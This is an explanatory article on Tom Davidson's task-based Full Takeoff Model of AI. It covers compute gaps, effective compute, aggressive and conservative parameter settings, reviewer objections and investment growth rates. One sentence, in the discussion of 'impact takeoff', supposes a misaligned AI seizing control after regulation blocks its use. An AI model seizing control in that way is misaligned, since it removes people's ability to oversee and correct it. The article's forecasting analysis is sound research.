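# Task-based economic models of AI takeoff speed, and what aggressive, best-guess and conservative settings predict

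## What does a task-based model of AI takeoff measure?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A short takeoff gives governments and researchers little time to act on what they learn from weaker systems about stronger ones, and makes it more likely that one company or state pulls far ahead of the rest. A task-based model represents the economy and AI research as collections of tasks. The modeller assumes how much computation it takes to train AI that can do each share of the tasks, then simulates how long the world needs to get from AI that can do some of them to AI that can do all of them.

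The main example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff length as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Depending on its inputs, the model gives takeoff lengths from under half a year to 27 years.

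### Where takeoff starts and ends

Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. At the end point, AI systems could collectively replace all human cognitive work.

This definition doesn't require a sudden jump. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The older labels "slow" and "fast" are therefore confusing, because people have used "slow takeoff" for gradual progress, which can be over in three years.

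The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" for a later period. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, has a chapter on how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent, so his takeoff begins roughly where Davidson's ends. AI Impacts, a research group, gives Bostrom's categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). These categories can't be used to classify a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense. Davidson guesses that the later period would take less than a year, but he concentrates on the earlier one because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how long the world will have AI that is below human level but already hugely important.

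Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This test depends on the ratio between one doubling time and the next. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines doubling times of 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Using historical estimates of world output, he finds ratios between 2 and 3 for the doublings between 1100 and 1913 and below 2 for every doubling since, so even the industrial revolution falls short of his threshold for fast.

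Christiano's test is convenient because statisticians already measure output, but output can lag behind technology or fail to reflect it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates the problem with an economy split into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose the AI part starts at one fifty-thousandth of the whole and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3% a year. Total output rises by about a third over the first four years, then more than doubles in the fifth. The AI part grew at a constant rate throughout, yet the economy fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff because output didn't double over four years before it doubled in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues more generally in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people overrate world output as a measure of takeoff. Davidson partly agrees.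 He reports output figures, but his main measure is what AI could do.

### Tasks, and how much each one counts

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a person's work that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, working out the cause and deciding what to do next, but not when turning the wrench. The tasks are meant to be the smallest pieces into which a job divides, so that AI either can or can't do each of them.

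To say that AI can do 20% of tasks, one needs a way of counting them, and Davidson weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay for time spent on that task ÷ total pay for all work

Take an economy of two people. One earns $60,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time on correspondence, which comes to $15,000. The other earns $30,000 and spends a tenth of his time on it, which comes to $3,000. Correspondence then has a weight of $18,000 out of $90,000, or 20%. AI that could handle correspondence and nothing else would stand at the start of takeoff in this economy, though neither person's job would have disappeared. (Alexander describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of jobs. That is a convenient shorthand, but a fifth of all tasks could be spread thinly over almost every job.)

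The weights let us convert percentages of tasks into dollars. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and workers received about half of it. Automating 20% of their work is therefore worth roughly $10 trillion a year, and automating 1% roughly $500 billion. Davidson notes that the larger figure is a little high because many tasks have a physical component that AI without a body can't take over, but AI might also produce more at each task than the people it replaced. In 2023 he inferred from estimates of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

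Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the percentage from changing when the technology has not. If the weights moved with the economy, a task would lose weight soon after AI took it over, since a task's share of spending tends to fall once the task becomes cheap. But the choice of 2020 is arbitrary. An outside reader of Davidson's draft pointed out, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that machine translation had already become cheap by then, so translation may carry less weight than it would have had in 2000 or 2010. The reader suggested running the model with those earlier weights to see whether the results changed.

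Davidson himself notes that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since people invent new ones. He also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that whether AI can do one task depends on whether it already does neighbouring ones, and that nobody has a practical way to measure the percentage. I think this last problem is the most serious, because it means no one can simply observe the day takeoff begins.

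### Performing a task and automating it

AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI does the task, and if they could finish these changes within a year by making them a priority. For example, AI can't readily draft contracts if a law firm would first need three years to rebuild its records.

AI can *readily automate* a task if it can readily perform the task and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing it. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The number of copies needed can also grow as automation proceeds. If the people who used to write emails move into programming, replacing all the programmers takes more copies than before.

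Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task, even if only one copy is running. Full automation requires enough copies to perform those tasks for the whole workforce. In his simulations, this distinction usually changes takeoff length by less than a year, because computing power for running AI is rarely the constraint. The exception is when training AGI takes little computing power, because AGI would then arrive while the world's stock of chips was still small.

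The price of running AI plays little part in the model, because Davidson concludes that AI will be cheaper than a person at most tasks by the time it can do them. When he wrote, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second rented for about $1 an hour. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so running the equivalent of a brain would cost around $10 an hour. He acknowledges that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

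Takeoff length measures what AI could do, so AI could reach the 100% mark while regulators, cautious managers or distrustful customers kept most of it out of use. Davidson calls the corresponding change in the world "impact takeoff". He expects it to be slower in most cases, but describes an extreme case in which it is faster because regulation blocks almost all economic use until a misaligned AI seizes control. He thinks impact is probably more important but capability is easier to forecast, because forecasting impact requires forecasting capability and also guessing about law, equipment and habit. He acknowledges that his capability measure may rely on concepts that make sense only inside a growth model.

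### Effective compute and the basic calculation

The model links these percentages to the amount of computation used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Because algorithms improve over time and achieve more with each FLOP, Davidson counts *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020.

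Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run in 2025, and each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. The run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because that is how much a developer would have needed in 2020 for the same result. The general formula is:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

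This relies on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment. He calls this amount the AGI training requirement, though "full-automation requirement" is a plainer name. Under this assumption, every later discovery only reduces the computation needed. The reader of his draft doubted that this holds for techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because they may change what a system can do in ways that a measure of efficiency misses.

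If one accepts the assumption, takeoff becomes a problem of distance and speed. The distance is the *compute gap*, meaning how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform 100% of tasks than AI that can readily perform 20%. Researchers count it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each of which is a factor of ten; Davidson's best guess is 4. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows. So, roughly:

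takeoff length ≈ compute gap ÷ average speed of crossing it

The full report works through a case with a gap of 6 OOMs, from a weaker AI that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to AGI at 10³⁶. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These rates compound continuously, and because the three quantities multiply together, their rates add up to 110%. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^(1.1*t) in *t* years, or about half an OOM a year, and takes 12.6 years to grow a millionfold. The Full Takeoff Model replaces this constant growth rate with a simulated one, which rises as AI automates parts of the research that produces better chips and algorithms.

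### Where the model comes from

The distance half of the calculation comes from *Bio Anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her central estimate of the training requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, and she projected the growth of training runs to estimate when they would pass it. Davidson raised the requirement by one OOM, to 10³⁶ FLOP, reasoning that AI able to do every cognitive task is harder to build.

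Bio Anchors has a single threshold, so it gives a date but no takeoff length. Davidson added a lower threshold for partial automation and used growth economics to model how partly capable AI affects the economy in the meantime. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's accompanying mathematical summary, names work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones as a forerunner, and Davidson considers his treatment of automation closest to that in a 2000 paper by Robin Hanson. In models of this family, machines take over production one task at a time, and the tasks still left to people limit how much the economy gains.

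The Full Takeoff Model applies that idea separately to goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has its own production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which one number sets how well plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones. At each step of the simulation, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The three functions then give the output of the economy and of the two kinds of research, which determine how large the next training run can be.

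Davidson presented a draft of the report in March 2023 at *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, an event at the AI governance research centre GovAI, and published the report that June. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduced a public website where anyone can run the model with their own parameter values.

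### The three settings

Those values are the model's parameters. They include the full-automation requirement, the compute gap and the returns to research, which are the number of times hardware or software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Others set how fast spending grows after "wake-up", when investors recognise AI's economic potential and start to invest more. For each parameter, Davidson chose a best guess, an aggressive value that makes takeoff faster and a conservative value that makes it slower. A *setting* is a full set of one kind: all the best guesses, all the aggressive values or all the conservative values.

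The three settings are Davidson's judgements of plausible low, central and high values for each parameter, not percentiles. Some are based on data, and he calls others wild guesses. To see how the results varied, he also drew parameter values at random, giving half the weight to the range between the conservative value and the best guess and half to the range between the best guess and the aggressive value. Only the full-automation requirement could fall outside its conservative and aggressive values. The aggressive setting puts every parameter at its fast end at once, which is a much more demanding condition than any one of them being there, so its takeoff length has no probability attached.

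"Aggressive" also refers only to the length of takeoff, and an aggressive setting can delay full automation. If the compute required for full automation stays fixed, a narrower compute gap means that the 20% mark requires more compute. Takeoff is then shorter, but AI good enough to speed up research arrives later, and so does the 100% mark.

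## How much more compute does full automation need than partial automation?

Two inputs to the Full Takeoff Model, the full-automation requirement and the compute gap, determine how much training compute it takes to automate each task. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ranks the requirement first and the gap second among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

### The full-automation requirement

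The largest public training run as of July 2022 produced PaLM, a Google language model, and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson's median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is more than 300 billion times that.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what Cotra calls *horizon length*, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change improved it. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a business might wait months to see the results of a decision. A model that needs a year of experience per data point takes about 30 million times as much computation to train (7.5 OOMs more) as a model of the same size that needs a second. Nobody knows how long a horizon full automation would need, so Cotra gave a probability distribution over requirements. Davidson uses her distribution shifted up by one OOM, except that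 he cuts the probability of needing more computation than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

The outside reviewer of Davidson's draft had little faith in this way of estimating the requirement. The reviewer wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that it wouldn't be surprising if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapse count, because they have less noise, run faster in series and learn by a different method. Human-level AI would then have been within one order of magnitude of the systems of the time.

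Davidson acknowledges that his median is higher than some people's, so he also ran the model with a distribution whose median is about 10³¹ FLOP, still about 3 million times the compute used to train PaLM. A lower requirement brings full automation sooner and also shortens takeoff, partly because it leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation.

### Eight considerations about the compute gap

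Davidson explains the compute gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured AI progress as water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and science and art on the peaks. In Davidson's version, each task is a patch of land. Its area is proportional to what people earned from the task in 2020, and its height is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do it. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

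His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, but he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. Since nobody can measure the gap directly, he collected eight relevant considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Davidson's reading of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement | At most about 12 OOMs if the requirement is 10³⁶ | 5 |
| Limits of 2022 systems | Under about 9 OOMs | 3 |
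| Differences between domains | Over 3 OOMs, best guess 5, as many as 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | Over 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise, no figure | 4 |

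If existing AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the compute gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them must be smaller than the gap between existing AI and full automation. From PaLM to 10³⁶ FLOP is about 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, which doesn't fit its own inputs.) Davidson then lowered the limit. After reading papers on scaling and trying out OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, he judged that a 300-fold increase over PaLM, to 10²⁷ FLOP, wouldn't be enough to automate 20% of tasks. That leaves a gap of at most 9 OOMs.

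Davidson also tried extrapolating the value of the AI market, which seemed to double about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could do 1% of tasks and each further doubling of value requires ten times more training compute, getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings. That puts the 20% mark above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and leaves at most 7.5 OOMs before full automation. He didn't know how reliable the market figures were. He settled on a 20% mark above 10²⁷ and probably above 10²⁸ FLOP, but said he would go lower if the full-automation requirement were low.

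**Differences between domains.** Some tasks suit AI much better than others. Tasks are easier for AI if there is plenty of data to learn from, if checking an answer is easier than producing one, or if the work rewards memory and constant attention. Tasks that demand very high reliability, such as driving, are harder. To estimate the size of these differences, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how larger GPT models would perform on a set of benchmarks. The first benchmark passes a score of 90% about 4 OOMs of training compute before the last if the extrapolation is a straight line, and about 5 OOMs before if it is an S-shaped curve.

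Davidson brought this down to 4 OOMs by leaving out text completion, which is very close to what GPT models are trained on. He then took off another OOM because following the Chinchilla scaling laws, which increase training data in step with model size, gets more from each FLOP. Finally, he added 2 OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are suitably hard for current models, which narrows the range of difficulty, and nobody selects paid work that way. The result is about 5 OOMs, but the last adjustment is half as big as the original estimate and has no data behind it.

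Some tasks might also need a kind of training that takes more compute for a model of similar size. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The first GPT model was nearly as large, with 117 million parameters, but took only 10¹⁹ FLOP. If parts of the economy need training like AlphaStar's while others need only training like GPT's, the gap could grow by around 4 OOMs. This is why Davidson finds a gap of 8 OOMs plausible.

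**Improvement within one domain.** GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson assumes its algorithms were about 3 times as efficient, for a total of 2.5 OOMs. People who have used both models can judge how much difference this made. Davidson's rough sense was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more jumps of that size to do all of them, which gives 5 OOMs, or 4 with Chinchilla scaling.

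In Go, about 2,800 Elo rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points. At that rate, crossing the human range would take 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Intermediate amateurs are rarely paid to play Go, so Davidson also measured from just below professional level, which lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs. He treats these figures as too low, because getting better at one game is easier than getting better at everything people are paid to do.

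Davidson estimated from three sets of studies that a person with a 10% larger brain scores about 4.5 IQ points higher. A meta-analysis gave 4.5 to 6 points, a study of 13,608 people gave 4, and a comparison of siblings gave 3.5. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which at 4.5 points each would add roughly 110 points. That would raise someone's IQ from 45 to 155. Davidson thinks a person with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of paid cognitive tasks, and a person with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of them.

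He then assumed that enlarging an AI model has the same effect as enlarging a brain. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much computation, and the gap is 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If the model's data is also held fixed, training takes only ten times as much computation, and the gap is 1 OOM. Starting at IQ 70 and stopping at 125 would halve the gap again.

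Comparisons between species suggest a gap of 1 to 6 OOMs. A human brain is about 3 times the size of a chimpanzee's and perhaps uses its size 3 times as well, which implies a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs of training compute. A rat's brain is 100 times smaller than a human's, and Davidson thought it "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. That would make the gap 4 to 6 OOMs. He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

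The extrapolation from IQ goes far beyond the data, since no study includes people whose brains are ten times the normal size. It also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people. Davidson notes that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet calculators do it easily.

**Horizon length.** If the AI at the 20% mark learned from tasks with a ten-second horizon and full automation required a one-month horizon, that difference alone would account for about 5 OOMs of compute. Davidson gives this argument little weight because the concept is disputed and the two levels of AI might not have very different horizons. He gives it more weight when the compute requirement for full automation is high, since long horizons are a likely reason for a high requirement.

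The main reason to expect a smaller gap is that partly automating a job may be impractical. In Davidson's toy example, there are 100 small tasks, every job consists of 90 of them, and it isn't practical to hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the tasks one by one in random order, almost nothing changes until it can do nearly 90 of the 100, and then automation reaches all the jobs at about the same time. In such an economy, AI that could *readily* perform 20% of tasks would be only a little weaker than AI that could perform all of them. The definition of "readily" strengthens this effect because it gives organisations only a year to rearrange their work.

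Davidson arrived at 4 OOMs partly by taking a weighted average of these estimates and partly by judgement. He thinks a gap of less than 2 OOMs doesn't fit how AI has improved with scale, and one much above 5 doesn't fit the evidence from brains. The figure also depends on how much compute full automation requires. His best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation requires only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it requires 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

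### From two numbers to a curve

The simulation needs to know how much computation unlocks every percentage of tasks, not only 20% and 100%. It builds the whole curve from the requirement and the gap, using the rule that the distance from 1% to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%, measured in OOMs. So:

compute for 20% = full-automation requirement ÷ 10^gap

compute for 1% = full-automation requirement ÷ 10^(1.5 × gap)

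Davidson's best guesses are that training AI to automate 100% of tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP, 20% takes 10³², and 1% takes 10³⁰. On these estimates, each tenfold increase in training compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Davidson thinks this pattern is very likely, because recent increases in training compute seemed to unlock few tasks and he expects a gradual transition to larger gains.

His best guess was that getting from 1% to 20% takes at least as many OOMs as getting from 20% to 100%. He used a factor of one half instead because his best guess would have ruled out too many combinations of the two inputs. For example, if full automation requires 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs, the 20% mark is at 10²⁶. If the lower stretch is also 4 OOMs, the 1% mark is at 10²². PaLM used 300 times that much, so AI should have been able to do far more than 1% of tasks in 2022, but the size of the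 AI market suggested less than 1%.

Halving the lower stretch makes the clash much smaller but doesn't remove it, because the 1% mark rises only to 10²⁴ FLOP, still below PaLM's 3 × 10²⁴. If we ignore improvements in algorithms between 2020 and 2022, then to keep the 1% mark above PaLM, the gap can be at most about 3.7 OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, 4.3 for 10³¹ and 7.7 for 10³⁶. The top of Davidson's range, 8 OOMs, therefore slightly exceeds the limit for his own median requirement of 10³⁶.

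This means a user of the model can't choose the two inputs independently. Someone who expects full automation to need fairly little compute has to either accept a narrow gap or explain why AI that could already do a good share of the world's work was generating so little revenue. When Davidson drew parameter values at random, he redrew the other parameters whenever a combination implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap in his samples from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

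The compute needed to *run* AI at each task follows a similar curve. Davidson's central values are 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for AI at the 20% mark and 10¹⁷ for AGI, a spread of 2 OOMs instead of the 4 for training. The spread is narrower because a model that needs 10 times as much compute to run typically needs 100 times as much to train, and because a longer horizon increases training compute without affecting the compute needed to run the finished model.

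Davidson suspected that the exact shape of the curves matters much less than the size of the gap. But he left open whether a tail of tasks might be unusually hard. Such a tail could make takeoff much longer, because takeoff isn't over until AI can do the last of them.

### The reviewer's objection

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer accepted that the gap was probably the model's most important input but objected to some of the evidence for it. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest one, and the reviewer argued that improvement within a single domain is weak evidence of this. AI had already passed the best humans in many domains but had not made a start in others, so the distance across one domain can be far smaller than the distance between domains. The distance across one domain can also overstate the gap. Only the very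 best Go players make a living from the game, and the difference between them and beginners owes a lot to practice and motivation.

The reviewer also objected to the averaging. The evidence from brains is informative, because IQ is general and practice doesn't improve it much. But relying on it means assuming that the tasks people find easy are also the ones AI finds easy. Suppose we plot tasks on a chart, with their difficulty for people on the horizontal axis and their extra difficulty for machines on the vertical axis. The evidence from IQ measures only the horizontal distance, whereas automation has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. So the 2 OOMs from brain size would be a minimum, and the true gap could be much larger. If one argument shows that the gap is over 2 OOMs and another that it's over 5, we should conclude that it's over 5, and averaging them makes no sense.

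The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. A primate brain that grew larger might overtake humans at nearly everything at once because it's built like ours. AI is built differently, so it will probably become useful in many domains well before it overtakes people in all of them.

The reviewer wanted to give the comparison between domains much more weight, and pointed out that the gaps within and between domains might add up. If language tasks and reinforcement-learning tasks each span 4 OOMs of compute, and reinforcement learning also needs 4 OOMs more to begin with, then the hardest reinforcement-learning task could need over 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task. This gap matters only if people are paid to do tasks at both extremes.

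Davidson's published text partly addresses the objection. He uses Moravec's landscape, which the reviewer had recommended. He also labels the evidence from brains and from within one domain as "low-end", and repeatedly notes that these figures are underestimates because AI is better suited to some tasks than others. But his best guess is still 4 OOMs, and he still gives the weighted average as one of the reasons for it.

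The reviewer is right about the logic of lower bounds. If we drop the evidence from brains and from within one domain, we are left with about 5 OOMs from benchmarks and over 5 from horizon length, which would raise the best guess by at least an OOM. It should not go much higher, because these "bounds" are themselves rough estimates, and the largest of several rough estimates is likely to be too high. The difficulty of partly automating jobs also supports a lower estimate, and Davidson gave it one of his highest weights.

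The reviewer also had doubts about that last argument. Slow adoption shortens the period between AI's first large effects and full automation, as a narrower gap would, but events in between could unfold quite differently. The reviewer therefore wanted the model to include delays explicitly rather than shrink the gap to account for them.

Measuring every task in 2020 FLOP assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer questioned this assumption, citing a 2021 paper by Droppo and Elibol that compared transformers, the design behind GPT, with an older design called the LSTM. Both improved with more training computation, but transformers improved faster, so their advantage grew with scale. By the reviewer's calculation, going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase this advantage by a factor of about 150, and three such changes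 in design would increase it by a factor of several million. If so, a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP could be correct and still be several OOMs easier to reach than the figure suggests.

The reviewer thought that if something like the Full Takeoff Model is right, the gap is probably wider than Davidson estimates and takeoff could last longer. But they also saw a good chance that new techniques would bring full automation much sooner and faster than such a model can represent.

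### Replacing training with thinking time

So far, we have assumed that each task needs a fixed amount of training. But a developer can often get better answers from the same model by using more compute on each question. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the most promising one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If training compute rises with the square of model size, as Chinchilla scaling implies, a model 30 times larger would need about 900 times as much training compute. So 2 OOMs of extra compute at run time would have improved results as much as almost 3 OOMs of extra training compute.

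This could matter a lot near the end of takeoff, because the chips that trained AGI could run a huge number of copies of it. Suppose the 10³⁶ FLOP training run lasts four months (about 10⁷ seconds), so the chips perform the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP per second. In his summary, Davidson assumes that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the central value in the full report. The chips could then run 10¹³ copies, or 10 trillion. By comparison, he estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI.

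A developer with that much spare capacity could stop training earlier and make up for it at run time. In Davidson's example, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, 100 times less than the requirement, then uses enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs. If the shortfall in training makes this run-time compute 100 times less productive, it still produces as much as a billion AGIs would. He estimates that such trades could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. Including them in the model brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess case.

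Davidson nevertheless left the trade off by default. He thought the experiments supported a trade of at least a few OOMs, but no more than that without additional tricks, while theory seemed to allow it to continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between theory and experiment, having worked through a theoretical model in which the trade runs out after about 3 OOMs. The reviewer thought the trade should be on by default because the results are so sensitive to it and developers would obviously make it.

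The trade's effect on the gap is less clear. If thinking time reduced the training needed for every task by the same factor, the gap would stay the same. But it probably helps more with some tasks than others. Generating 100 answers is useful only if someone or something can recognise the best one, which is easy for a computer program that comes with tests and hard for a business strategy that takes a year to show results. If the tasks that are hard to check are also the hardest ones for AI, thinking time widens the gap. But spare computing power is most plentiful just before full automation, so the last tasks might benefit most, which would narrow the gap.

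Developers have since made the trade a normal part of their products. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent *reasoning model*, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. They use mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train these models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The reviewer was right that developers would use the trade, and an economic model that leaves it out is hard to defend in 2026.

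Reasoning models don't show how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute can be replaced by extra compute at run time. The reinforcement learning that teaches them to use their thinking time is itself extra training, so only part of their improvement over earlier models comes from run-time compute. The clearest gains have also been in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so Davidson's estimate of 1 to 3 OOMs is still a guess for most paid work.

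## How fast would rising investment alone close the gap?

A gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes 4 years to cross if the effective compute in the largest training run grows tenfold every year, and 16 years if it grows tenfold every four years. Davidson first estimated how fast investors, chip makers and human researchers could increase effective compute without AI automation. At that rate, crossing a 4-OOM gap would take about 8 years. This is roughly the takeoff we would see if companies built ever more capable AI but used it only for demonstrations.

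### From growth rates to orders of magnitude

The growth rates of the three factors of effective compute add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

These are continuous rates, so 40% growth makes something 49% larger after one year. Tenfold growth in a year takes a continuous rate of 230.3%, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303. So:

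OOMs per year = continuous growth rate ÷ 2.303

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argued that better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If so, the simple sum underestimates the speed.

### What happens at wake-up

When Davidson wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. He thought AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before full automation. He expected investors and governments to spend as fast as they usefully could once they recognised this potential, which he calls "wake-up". The Full Takeoff Model assumes wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, which is worth about $3 trillion a year. The simpler calculation here assumes wake-up has happened by the time takeoff starts at 20%.

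Davidson bases his growth rates for investment on industries that faced a sudden surge in demand, rather than deriving investment from the profits that companies expect. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

### More chips, and a larger share of them in one run

Spending on the largest training run equals the world's spending on AI computation multiplied by the share that goes to that run. Davidson's best guess is that world spending doubles about every three years after wake-up, a continuous rate of 22%. He assumed that buyers would pay for as many chips as the industry could make, so he looked at how fast production can grow:

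- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips, increased its revenue at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021.
- Countries fighting in the Second World War mostly increased munitions output at 20% to 45% a year.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories can double in that time, production grows at 14% to 35% a year.

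Davidson discounted the munitions figures because chips have a much more complicated supply chain than munitions, and the factory figures because doubling the number of factories that fast seemed optimistic. He then averaged what was left. He would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

The share of computation that goes to the largest training run can grow much faster, but only for a while. Davidson took 10% of a year's global computation as a realistic maximum, which a developer would reach by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 OOMs below that maximum. He expected spending on the largest run to grow about 400-fold by 2030 while the world's supply of computation grew fivefold, which would leave room for the share to grow another 1 to 2 OOMs after that.

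By his rough estimate, this share grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He guessed that it would grow more slowly after wake-up, roughly tripling every year, because it's hard to make so many chips work efficiently on a single run. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, but his totals use about 75%, which is only slightly faster than doubling every year. The calculations below also use 75%.

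### Why better chips arrive late

To predict progress in chips and algorithms, Davidson uses a *semi-endogenous growth model*. In this kind of model, research spending drives progress, but ideas get harder to find as the field advances. Its core is a short formula:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r

*r* is the returns to research, so efficiency grows *r* times as fast as cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Davidson's best guess for *r* is 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, so each doubling takes 14% more research than the last for hardware and 74% more for software. If research spending stayed flat, progress would keep slowing down.

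The hardware figure comes from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most AI. Between 2006 and 2022, their FLOP per dollar grew at 28% a year while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew at 5.4%, which gives a return of 5.2 (28 ÷ 5.4). For computer hardware in general, Davidson calculated returns of 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The Full Takeoff Model allows for returns to fall further as chips approach physical limits.

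Annual spending on hardware research was growing at about 5% when Davidson wrote, and he guessed that the growth rate would rise to 17% after wake-up. For comparison, American defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget grew at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. At 17%, with returns of 5.2, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow at 88% a year, doubling about every nine months.

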